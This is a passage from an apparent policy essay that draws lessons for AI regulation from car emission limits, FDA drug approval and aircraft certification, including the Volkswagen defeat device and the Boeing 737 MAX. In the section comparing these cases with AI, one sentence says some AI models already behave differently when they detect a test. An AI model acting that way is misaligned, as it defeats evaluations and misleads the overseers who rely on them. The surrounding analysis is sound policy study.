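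Technology forcing sometimes works less well than it did with the exhaust limits. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, compare those limits with a federal airbag mandate of 1969 and argue that how officials implement such a rule strongly affects which technologies develop and spread. Regulators first wanted automatic protection for front-seat passengers by 1973, but airbags were not required in all new American cars until the late 1990s.

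### The hold-up problem

The 1970 law let the EPA block the sale of any new car that failed the exhaust limits. The D.C. Circuit said the EPA would "undoubtedly never" use this power against the big carmakers, because about one in seven American jobs depended on making cars. The law's main sponsor, Senator Edmund Muskie, had said that Congress would step in if a shutdown seemed near.

Economists call the resulting difficulty a hold-up problem. If companies expect the regulator to give way when nobody can comply, they can get an easier rule by doing too little research. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, describes the interaction in four stages:

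1. The regulator announces a future limit that is too expensive to meet with existing technology.
2. Companies decide how much to spend on research that would make compliance cheaper.
3. The regulator looks at the results and keeps, tightens or relaxes the limit.
4. Companies sell their products under the final limit.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a limit would bring cleaner air worth $10 billion. Complying would cost the industry $15 billion with existing technology, or $6 billion after $1 billion of research. If the industry does the research, the regulator enforces the limit, because the benefit exceeds the remaining cost of $6 billion, and the industry pays $7 billion in all. If the industry does no research, complying would cost $15 billion, which is more than the benefit, so a sensible regulator drops the limit and the industry pays nothing. The industry therefore does no research,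 although society would have been $3 billion better off with it.

A regulator who could not back down would get the research, since the industry would rather pay $7 billion than $15 billion. The threat doesn't have to be certain, either. If the regulator would enforce the limit with probability r even when the industry was unprepared, research would pay whenever

15r > 7,

or when r is above about 47 percent. Ruckelshaus's refusal in 1972 probably helped for this reason. It kept companies working on converters for another 11 months, during which they could not be sure of an extension.

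According to Puller's summary, Yao's *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (1988) finds that an industry that chooses its research spending jointly will spend too little if the regulator doesn't know how much the industry could achieve. *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* (Gersbach and Glazer, 1999) shows that a tax on emissions may not solve the problem but that tradeable permits can. A company that has fallen behind can buy the right to pollute from one that has not, so the government can keep the rule without forcing any company to close. This works for exhaust because lower emissions from one car can offset higher emissions from another. Permits would make little sense for AI systems if a single unsafe system could cause a catastrophe.

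A company may break with its competitors and invest heavily in finding a cheap way to comply, then lobby for regulation, because a strict limit would then hurt its rivals more than itself. Puller gives the example of Whirlpool, which designed more efficient refrigerators and campaigned for tougher energy standards. When this motive is strong enough, a regulator who is free to change the limit can get more innovation than one who is bound to it, because companies know that an invention may lead to a stricter limit for their rivals.

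In 1973, Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors in cutting emissions, and the D.C. Circuit feared that this lead would hurt Ford. If a rival proved unable to meet the limit in 1974, the government would probably relax it to what the rival could achieve, after Ford had already equipped its factories for something stricter. Ford's cars would then be more expensive and drive less well than the rival's. The judges saw no remedy for this, which was one reason they preferred an early extension of the deadline to a late one.

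It is uncertain how far the carmakers deliberately held back. Chrysler spent between a sixth and a tenth as much on emission control as Ford or General Motors, and about a third as much for each dollar of sales. In his decision, which the Senate Committee on Public Works reprinted, Ruckelshaus said he was "seriously troubled" by this, although he noted that American Motors spent about as little for its size. Engelhard, a catalyst supplier, alleged that Chrysler had turned it down partly because Engelhard had testified so forcefully that the limits were achievable. But General Motors and Ford had committed themselves to factories and tools before the final designs existed, which companies counting on a delay would hardly do. Both invested enough to be nearly ready while arguing for delay.

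California gave way more clearly. In 1990 it required large carmakers to sell a rising share of vehicles with no exhaust emissions, starting at 2 percent in 1998. Eisler explains in *Public policy, industrial innovation, and the zero-emission vehicle* that in practice this meant battery-powered cars. According to Puller, the state rolled the schedule back several times because few vehicles that met the standard were commercially feasible. The hold-up model predicts this outcome, but it would also have occurred if the companies had tried hard and batteries had not been good enough. Regulators usually have trouble telling these two explanations apart.

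Governments still relax such rules, and companies that prepared for them still object. In 2025 the European Commission delayed compliance with limits on carmakers' fleet emissions until 2027 after pressure from the industry. Manufacturers that had already invested heavily in electric cars complained that the delay weakened the case for investing further (Petersson, 2026, *Regulatory hold-up in the European car industry*). In the United States, UC Davis (2025) lists a federal decision to revoke California's Clean Air Act waiver among the obstacles to the state's zero-emission goals. Such waivers had let California set stricter limits than the rest of the country since before 1975.

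### Volkswagen's software

A carmaker can also build cars that meet a limit only during testing. In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing illegal software in about 480,000 diesel cars sold in the United States. In the official laboratory test, the car ran on rollers and followed a fixed pattern of speeds. The software recognized the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It turned on the full emission controls during the test and reduced them in ordinary driving.

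On the road, the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's notice to the company. The limit by then was 0.07 grams per mile, so the worst result was about 2.8 grams, a little below the 1974 limit.

Engineers at West Virginia University attached portable instruments to two Volkswagen diesels and drove them on ordinary roads. One emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the laboratory. Volkswagen first blamed technical problems. It admitted that its software cheated on the laboratory test only after the EPA and California refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. Laboratory testing had failed to catch the cheating for years, but regulators' power to withhold approval helped expose it once outsiders had evidence from the road.

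### How far the comparison with AI goes

In 1970 carmakers had no device that could meet the exhaust limits, but everyone agreed on what it had to do, and engineers could measure their progress. They could test a car's exhaust, change the catalyst and test again. General Motors said in 1973 that it was on "a very steep learning curve." There is no agreed measure of the catastrophic risk from an AI model, so a developer could not tell whether a month of safety work had brought it closer to the threshold. Technology forcing is more likely to work for narrower properties that evaluators can measure repeatedly, such as how often a model helps with a prohibited request. Even then, a good result could mislead, because some AI models already behave differently when they detect a test.

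The EPA and the National Academy of Sciences could both measure a car's emissions, but they disagreed about how a catalytic converter would perform after 50,000 miles. The equivalent forecast for AI is how a model will behave with millions of users over many months, and regulators have far less experience to base it on.

The EPA could also relax the limit for a year without doing much harm, because a car slightly over the limit does only slightly more harm and one year's cars are a small part of all those on the road. For the same reason, California could serve as a trial market. Gradual introduction suits AI harms that build up in a similar way, such as those from a chatbot's bad advice. It is much less suitable for a model that could help someone cause a pandemic, because a single release might be enough to lead to one.

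The threat to block a sale may be more believable for AI than it was for cars. Under the 1970 law, a carmaker that failed would have had no new cars to sell. An AI developer whose latest model fails can still earn money from earlier models that passed, so a government can refuse one release without closing the company. Pressure to relax the threshold would grow if no developer could pass for several years and investors had paid for computing capacity that only new models could use. The regulator would then need to know whether developers could meet the threshold. Ruckelshaus could ask the catalyst makers, which had their own test results and would profit if the limits stayed. An AI regulator would have to find, or pay for, a comparable source of evidence outside the developers.

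## Drug approval since 1962 and the proposal to copy it for AI

The officials who enforced the exhaust limits had to rely on tests that carmakers and their suppliers chose to run when judging what carmakers could achieve. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine can be sold in the United States, has more control over its evidence. It tells drug companies how to test their products and sees the results before it decides. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes the FDA as the model cited most often in calls for stricter AI regulation.

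### How approval works

Under the first federal drug law, passed in 1906, the government could act only against drugs already on sale, and it had to prove that a label was false. In *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, Junod describes the case of Banbar, a weed extract sold in the 1930s as a treatment for diabetes. The seller showed the court letters from grateful customers. Officials matched the letters with the same customers' death certificates, but the seller still won because the government could not prove an intent to defraud.

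In 1937 an untested liquid medicine containing a chemical relative of antifreeze killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

The present system dates from 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept the drug off the American market because the company's evidence was too weak. But the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* reports that the company had distributed it to nearly 20,000 American patients without the agency's knowledge. The FDA later identified 17 American cases of birth defects linked to the drug. The 1938 law blocked the sale of thalidomide but barely regulated its experimental use.

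The 1962 amendments tightened control of experiments on people and required companies to provide "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled" studies that a drug worked. The FDA also had to approve a drug before it could go on sale, whereas its silence had previously counted as approval.

Rules that the FDA issued in 1963 set out the stages of testing. A company first shows, usually with animal tests, that it is reasonable to give the drug to people. Phase I typically checks safety in 20 to 80 people. Phase II uses up to a few hundred patients to test whether the drug works, and Phase III extends the test to several hundred or several thousand. The strictest trials randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors know who got which until the end. The company then submits its results, and the FDA approves or rejects the drug.

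After approval, companies must report side effects, and the FDA can change the label, ask for more studies or withdraw the drug. This part of the system is weaker than the review before approval. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. The AI Now Institute concludes that the FDA's power peaks just before a drug enters the market, when the company most needs its cooperation. This evidence supports Weil's objection that approval removes much of a company's reason to keep working on safety.

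### The work that the rule created

Before 1962, much of the evidence companies sent the FDA consisted of testimonials. William Goodrich, the agency's chief counsel, recalled that companies handed out samples to doctors, and a doctor would write back, "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine." One expert estimated in 1951 that 45 percent of clinical trials had no control group, so nobody could tell whether the patients in them would have recovered without the drug.

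The 1962 law also ordered the FDA to check whether the drugs it had approved since 1938 worked. The agency hired the National Academy of Sciences, which set up 30 panels of six experts each. The panels examined about 3,400 formulations with 16,000 claimed uses, and found only 12 percent of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed. After further studies, hearings and lawsuits, the FDA judged about a third of the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 to be ineffective. According to Junod, the review removed more than 1,000 drugs and drug combinations from the market.

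A company defending an older drug needed positive results from at least two studies. Rules that took effect in 1970 made clear that studies without controls didn't count. Standards for new drugs rose too. Robert Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972, described most of the old studies as "inadequate beyond belief," but said researchers came to expect every trial to have a hypothesis and a plan of analysis. In an FDA history, he says the demand for controlled studies "changed all of medical science."

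The 1962 law made drug companies routinely use randomized trials, a method that predated it. British researchers had published a randomized trial of the antibiotic streptomycin in 1948, and American medical scientists were already developing the technique. Adopting it was easier than the task Congress gave carmakers, who had to perfect a device that no one had mass-produced. A similar law for AI could make developers adopt good existing tests fairly quickly, but it would offer less assurance that they could invent tests for catastrophic risks.

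Congress left "adequate and well-controlled" undefined. Drug companies accepted the phrase in a last-minute compromise without seeing how much it would require, and experts filled in the details over the next eight years. The FDA initially knew less about good trials than researchers at the National Institutes of Health did, and it learned partly by reviewing the old drugs. An AI law could also specify the kind of evidence required and leave the details until later. In 1962, though, specialists already agreed on basics such as control groups and the random assignment of patients.

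Carpenter and Ezell give two reasons why drug companies test more than they otherwise would. The FDA usually wants stronger evidence than a company would need to convince itself. Companies also earn most of their profit from new drugs, so they expect to return to the FDA repeatedly and want a good reputation there. Leading AI developers depend on regularly releasing new models, so they might also want a good reputation with an AI regulator.

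### Wrong approvals and wrong delays

A regulator can make two kinds of error. It can approve a harmful product, or it can refuse or delay a good one. Suppose a product has a probability p of being harmful. Let H be the loss from approving it if it is harmful, and B the loss from blocking it if it is good. Approval is the better choice when

pH < (1 − p)B,

which is the same as

p < B / (B + H).

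If approving a harmful product and delaying a good one are equally bad for society, the regulator should approve any product that is more likely to be good than harmful. But suppose officials get nine times as much blame for approving a harmful product as for delaying a good one. If they want to minimize blame, they will approve only when the probability of harm is below 10 percent.

Officials have reason to fear a bad approval more than a delay. Doctors can often identify the patients whom a drug has injured, but nobody can name the people who would have survived if a drug had arrived two years earlier. Critics call these victims of delay an "invisible graveyard." Econlib, an economics website, quotes former FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt as saying that Congress had held more hearings criticizing approvals than the agency could count.

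Regulators do get blamed for delay when the people it harms can organize. In 1988, more than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand experimental treatments. In 1992 the agency formalized "accelerated approval," which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumor. The company must later confirm that patients do better.

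### The fall in new drugs

The best-known estimate of the 1962 law's cost is in Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), which starts from a sharp fall in the number of new drugs.

| Average per year | 1951–54 | 1955–58 | 1959–62 | 1963–66 | 1967–70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 39.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
| Other new drugs | 303.0 | 351.5 | 239.3 | 120.0 | 68.8 |

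A new chemical entity is a drug whose active compound nobody has sold before. Most of the others were new combinations of existing compounds.

Peltzman built a statistical model in which companies develop more drugs when they expect a larger market, with the expected market estimated from recent prescriptions and spending on doctors. The model fitted the years from 1948 to 1962 well, including a drop from 63 new compounds in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. For the years after 1962, it predicted a recovery to about 41 new compounds a year, but the actual average was about 16. Peltzman blamed the law for the whole difference.

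Peltzman concluded that the missing drugs were not mostly useless, and that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding bad ones. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases. In the expert ratings he collected, fewer than 10 percent of drugs were rated ineffective, both before and after the law. The FDA's review of older drugs found about a third ineffective, but it also covered drug combinations, which may explain much of the difference.

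Peltzman's article left out the law's effects on safety. It mainly weighed the cost of the law's new requirement to prove that drugs work. Drugs had already had to meet a safety standard since 1938. The article's estimate is therefore a poor guide to the net cost of a rule meant to prevent disasters.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, accept that innovation fell but object to attributing every change after 1962 to the law. Thalidomide had made companies and doctors more cautious, and better toxicology had made testing more expensive. Some scientists also thought that researchers had already made the easier discoveries. These factors could explain part of the rise in the cost of developing a new compound, which by one estimate went from $1.2 million in 1962 to $11.5 million in 1972.

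Britain offers a partial check, because it did not require proof that drugs worked until 1971. New drugs became rarer there too, which suggests that the American law was not the only cause. But the decline was steeper in the United States, which introduced 1.13 times as many new compounds as Britain in 1960–61 and only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. The comparison probably understates the law's effect, since many drugs sold in Britain came from American companies, and British companies developed drugs for the American market.

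Grabowski and colleagues also updated a model by the economist Martin Baily that tried to separate the effect of regulation from the effect of running out of easy discoveries. With five more years of data, Baily's measure of how far easy discoveries had run out no longer had a statistically significant effect, but the drop in productivity after 1962 remained large. Caution following thalidomide could still have caused part of that drop. The evidence as a whole suggests that the law caused a substantial part of the decline, though probably not all of it.

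The number of approvals a year has also varied widely since then under the same basic requirement. *Pharmaceutical Innovation and Drug Policy* cites an average of 37.2 in 1995–99 and 22.6 in 2005–09.

Critics' favorite example of harmful delay is the beta-blocker, a type of heart drug. The FDA first approved one, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, but did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* says that the FDA approved none of the new blood-pressure drugs that appeared in Britain between 1963 and 1973. Critics often say that beta-blockers could have saved at least 10,000 American lives a year.

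That figure began as an estimate for practolol, a beta-blocker sold in Britain. *Improvement in prognosis of myocardial infarction by long-term beta-adrenoreceptor blockade using practolol* (1975) reports a trial in 3,038 patients recovering from heart attacks. The drug improved their prospects, but the researchers had to stop the trial early because practolol was seriously damaging the eyes, skin and lining of the abdomen. Abraham and Davis (2006), in *Testing times*, call practolol Britain's first drug disaster after thalidomide. The FDA's caution denied American patients the benefits of safer beta-blockers for years, but it also protected them from practolol.

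In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for faster decisions. The goal for 2002 was to finish every review of a new drug within ten months (Meadows, 2006, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*). The AI Now Institute warns that the fees give companies leverage, because the FDA has to submit its budget to them regularly.

The standard of proof has loosened as well. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* reports that the share of approvals backed by two main trials fell from about 81 percent in the mid-1990s to about 53 percent in 2015–17. Some of these changes helped patients who had no other treatment. They also show that a standard can loosen gradually, without a public decision to relax it like the one Congress made on car exhaust in 1977.

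### Approval costs and small companies

Much of the cost of approval does not depend on how many people will buy the product. If trials cost $500 million (an invented figure), a company expecting $5 billion in sales can pay for them, but one expecting $400 million cannot. A large company can also spread the cost of specialist staff over many products and survive a delay that would bankrupt a start-up.

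The effect is clearest for rare diseases. *Orphans in the Market* traces the idea of "orphan" drugs, which have too few patients to be profitable, to the years when the 1962 law was making trials more demanding. In 1983 Congress offered tax credits for trials of these drugs and promised the first company to win approval seven years without competition.

Evidence about company size is less clear. By the late 1970s, fewer independent American companies were discovering new drugs than in the years after the Second World War, and small firms in particular had stopped. But the other explanations for the fall in new drugs could also explain this. If approval costs had pushed companies toward bigger products, sales per new drug should have risen. According to Grabowski and colleagues, they rose from about $1.7 million a year for drugs introduced in 1957–61 to $3.2 million for those of 1967–71. But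 their figures imply that the whole market slightly more than doubled over the same period, so sales per new drug did not grow faster than the market.

Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warns that AI licenses would enrich the companies that held them. It argues that broadcast licenses, which were meant to serve the public, came to protect broadcasters from competition. It recommends a new agency and standards for all AI developers, but no license. That would protect small companies, but permission to earn revenue would not depend on safety work.

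A coverage threshold would preserve that link for the largest developers and exempt start-ups. Training a frontier model is already too expensive for most small companies, so approval costs might exclude few more competitors. The burden on small companies would be heavier if they also needed approval each time they modified someone else's model.

### How well the model fits frontier AI

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with the power to veto a product. They argue that it works for drugs under conditions that frontier AI does not yet meet.

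A regulator has to know what product it is approving. A drug is a particular molecule, so the FDA can combine the experience of thousands of patients who took the same thing. Other companies can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and either change may make it more dangerous. A law would have to say which changes require a new approval. Including every small update would give the regulator an enormous number of applications, but including only new models could let a dangerous modification escape review.

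The regulator also has to estimate the risk. Doctors know that many drugs can damage the liver, and they know how to detect the damage and what usually happens next. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular reaction, statisticians can be about 95 percent confident that it affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 people like them. Wasil and colleagues suggested a level of 1 in 100,000 for the worst AI risks. Showing with the same confidence that a risk is below that level would take about 300,000 cases without a failure.

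Running a model 300,000 times would not give the same assurance, because the runs would have to resemble real use, including attacks that nobody has thought of, and the model would have to behave as it does outside a test. The regulator would therefore not know p in the formula above. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish between risks that experts can list but not assign probabilities to and risks that nobody has imagined. They compare AI testing with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

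AI risks can also spread further than those of a drug, which mainly endangers the people who take it. A failed drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, but thieves could copy and use an unreleased AI model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval before a large training run. A model released in a country with weak rules could also cause harm elsewhere, which makes international agreement more important for AI than for drugs.

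Finally, someone has to check the developers' work. Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, who can use hundreds of regular measurements from each bank. AI developers have no comparable supervision and often keep details of their models secret.

Carpenter and Ezell still think that some parts of drug regulation could carry over. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that regulators could detect it through data centers, and the expense may keep the number of developers manageable. Reporting rules could come before a veto and give officials experience with definitions and tests, just as the 1906 drug law preceded those of 1938 and 1962. Strict rules can also spread abroad. Europe's drug standards were once looser than those of the United States but moved toward them. Carpenter and Ezell admit that the main weakness of this gradual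 approach is that a catastrophe might happen before regulators have learned enough to prevent it.

Drug regulators also use substitutes for outcomes that take too long to observe, such as blood pressure in place of heart attacks. The capability thresholds that Raman and colleagues propose for AI are similar substitutes. Drug researchers can later check whether lowering blood pressure prevented heart attacks, but AI researchers have few disasters against which to check the thresholds.

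The AI Now Institute, which takes no position on whether AI needs its own agency, thinks approval would work best for particular applications. A hospital tool that reads scans has a stated purpose, so a trial can test whether it works, but evaluators can't list every use of a general model. The institute wants developers to prove benefits as well as safety, because a regulator can't weigh risks against benefits that nobody has measured.

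Requiring approval for applications built on AI models would not stop the gravest misuse, because a person planning an attack with a general model would not ask for it. It could also put all the safety work on the company that adapts a model. Laufer and colleagues showed that this arrangement can reduce total safety when the required minimum is weak.

The institute's other main lesson is that requiring approval produces knowledge. Drug companies learned much of what they know about their products because they needed evidence to sell them. An approval requirement might likewise make AI developers find out how their systems work. The institute thinks fines give them less reason to do so, because rich companies can treat a fine as an ordinary business expense.

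### Objections to an "FDA for AI" in 2026

The proposal drew new attention in May 2026, when Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration might require developers to prove advanced AI safe before release, as drug makers must do for new drugs. The executive order that followed in June made testing voluntary.

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, published by the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Castro argues that AI models resemble software or speech more than drugs. The United States generally punishes harmful speech after publication rather than requiring permission beforehand. The comparison to speech suits a model's political opinions better than its ability to break into computers, which Castro accepts is a legitimate concern. A safety threshold limited to such abilities would interfere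 less with speech, although developers could still challenge it in court.

Castro also objects to delay. The Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, while developers often build AI models in months. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* makes the same comparison with drugs, which typically take 10 to 15 years to go from discovery to approval. Most of that time goes to research and trials, and AI tests need not wait for a disease to run its course. But even the FDA's ten-month review goal would use up much of a model's commercial life. An AI regulator would need a shorter deadline, perhaps one like the 60 days in the 1938 drug law. However, if missing the deadline meant automatic approval, an understaffed regulator would let models through unexamined.

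*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a general-purpose model could lead to more deaths than delaying a drug, because the model might speed up diagnosis, research and many other kinds of work. This is a serious drawback for models that pose only ordinary risks. For a model that might cause a catastrophe, the loss from a wrong approval could be far greater than the loss from a delay. If it were 1,000 times greater, approval would make sense only when the probability of catastrophe was below about 0.1 percent. The case for a strict bar therefore depends on applying it only to models that could plausibly cause such a catastrophe.

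Castro's point about foreign competition is harder to answer. An American law could stop foreign companies from selling unapproved models in the United States, but it could not easily stop people from downloading a model that a foreign developer had published. Europe moved toward American drug standards, which shows that other governments may follow a strict rule, but the move took decades.

Castro and Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a Cato Institute commentary, both fear that a government would use approval to punish companies it dislikes. But Londoño argues that an approval system set up by Congress would have to give public reasons, judge specific risks and let companies appeal. The White House restricted AI releases in 2026 without a formal system or these protections, and Londoño concludes that its informal approach may be worse than an FDA for AI.

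Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, objects to licensing in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. Ball doubts that one agency could understand every risk from a general-purpose technology, and thinks a license would give the agency too much control over the economy. Ball would instead require developers to disclose how they handle the most serious risks, pay for specialized government testing, and have private organizations check developers' safety claims.

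A narrower law could meet much of this objection. The agency could assess only the dangers that Ball singles out, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems that act on their own for long periods. Private evaluators could do the testing, and courts could review the agency's refusals. Ball's own plan would produce much of the same evidence while concentrating less power, but a developer with a bad report could still release its model unless someone had the authority to stop it.

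## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

A drug trial with a few thousand patients can detect fairly common side effects. Aircraft regulators require the most serious failures to be far rarer than that, so rare that no test program could verify that an aircraft meets the limit. Manufacturers have to argue that it does from the aircraft's design, much as an AI developer would in a safety case. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and others have compared AI models with aircraft.

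### One in a billion

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves American airliners in two steps. A type certificate approves the design, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. To get a type certificate, the manufacturer has to show by analysis or tests that the design meets every applicable rule.

Under the rule for equipment failures, the manufacturer lists the ways each system could fail and classifies each failure by how much harm it would do. A catastrophic failure would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. It must be "extremely improbable," which means that nobody expects it to happen during the combined life of all aircraft of that type. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) puts this probability at about one in a billion per flight hour.

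The table shows the maximum allowed rate of each kind of failure. The last column applies these rates to a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest rate per flight hour | Frequency in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 a year |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 30 a year |
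| Hazardous | Crew may not cope, a few deaths or serious injuries | 1 in 10 million | One every 3 years |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | One every 330 years |

The class also determines how much proof the manufacturer needs. For a minor failure, the manufacturer doesn't have to calculate a probability. For a major one, engineering judgment and the record of similar systems may be enough. The FAA expects a very thorough assessment of hazardous and catastrophic failures, normally with calculated probabilities if the system is complex. No single fault must be able to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks that fault is.

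The one-in-a-billion figure comes from British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this rate equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion hours. The figure was a rough estimate, but it started from a real accident rate. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes from which to derive a limit.

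### Why testing cannot show it

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n hours without a failure, statisticians usually set this chance at 5 percent:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, a manufacturer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate below one failure per billion hours, it would need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take a hundred aircraft flying day and night about 3,400 years.

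Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach the same conclusion about software that lives depend on. They also find that models that predict reliability from a program's improvement during testing do not remove the need for excessive testing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that engineers can scientifically justify only relatively modest claims about software reliability.

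Suppose an evaluator gives an AI model 10,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. The 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If users made a million such requests a day, a failure rate at that limit would produce about 300 harmful answers daily. At the same failure rate, a single user who made 10,000 independent attempts would have a 95 percent chance of getting at least one.

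AI evaluators can run many more trials than aircraft manufacturers, since a prompt costs much less than an hour of flight. But even three billion refusals would not show that a model met an aviation-style limit on failures, because test prompts are not a random sample of what attackers will try.

### What manufacturers do instead

Aircraft engineers assume that any component can fail and design the aircraft to survive the failure, usually through redundancy. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent sensors will both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is well within the limit.

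This works only if the failures are independent. If 1 in 100 sensor failures has a cause that disables both sensors, such as ice or a shared design mistake, both will fail about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. Engineers therefore search for shared causes, keep backup systems physically apart, and check whether a fire or burst tire could damage several systems at once.

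They also trace how failures spread. In one method, they start with a broken part and work out how it would affect the rest of the aircraft. In another, called fault tree analysis, they start with a disaster and work backward through every combination of faults that could cause it. If they know how often each part fails, they can calculate the probability of the disaster even if it has never happened.

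Software has no parts that wear out at a known rate, so manufacturers instead control how they develop it, by checking the requirements, the design and the finished program for mistakes. The FAA says this process raises confidence that they have found and corrected errors. It also warns that a calculated failure probability below one in a billion isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

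Some of this can carry over to AI. A developer can limit what a model has access to, or have a second system check its answers. But a neural network does not divide into parts with known failure rates, so a developer can't calculate a fault tree for it in the same way. If the developer trained the model and the checker on similar data, the same trick may fool both.

### What certification adds to the safety record

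Flying has become very safe. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (October 2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported a five-year world average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. U.S. airlines had had one passenger death in more than ten years. Assuming an average flight lasts two hours, the world rate is about one fatal crash per 5 to 6 million hours, compared with the British estimate of one severe accident per million hours in the 1960s.

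The reviewers credit certification with a major part of the improvement, but the one-in-a-billion limit alone cannot explain it. The limit has not changed since the Concorde program, and British regulators attributed only about a tenth of severe accidents to the systems it covers. The FAA has tightened other design rules since then.

Analysts also look for dangerous trends in data from flights that land safely. In testimony to Congress, the FAA said that airlines and others had voluntarily submitted more than 30 million digital flight records to a shared safety program. Regulators cannot use this evidence when they approve an aircraft before it enters service.

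Manufacturers also have their own reasons to avoid crashes. A crash is public, investigators usually find the cause, and airlines can buy from a competitor. No one can measure how much of the safety record is due to these pressures, because every airliner also needs a certificate. But the 737 MAX shows that certification, liability and reputation can all fail at once. *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) reports that the crashes cost Boeing billions of dollars, and the prospect of such losses had not prevented them.

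### How the 737 MAX passed

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. It was the 12th variant of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Under the rules for changed products, Boeing had to show that the parts it changed, and those affected by the changes, met the applicable standards, some of which dated from 1967. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this procedure, but that the procedure did not adequately cover how the changes worked together or how pilots would handle them.

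The MAX had larger engines, which tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with a switch, but if the false reading continued, MCAS would start again five seconds later.

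Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" rather than catastrophic. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing did so because it assumed that pilots would quickly notice the stabilizer moving, counteract the movement and, if it continued, follow an existing procedure for switching off the stabilizer's motor. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance.

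In simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabilizer as MCAS would but did not simulate the failed sensor, which would also have caused a stall warning and messages that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. Its test pilots therefore faced a simpler problem than airline pilots later did.

The assumption about pilots determined the level of safety that MCAS had to meet. The rules allow a major failure to happen up to 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, and the ban on single faults that cause catastrophes does not apply to major failures. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the guidance in force at the time, already said that a single failure should not prevent continued safe flight and landing. If Boeing had assumed that some pilots would react too slowly, it could not have let MCAS depend on one sensor.

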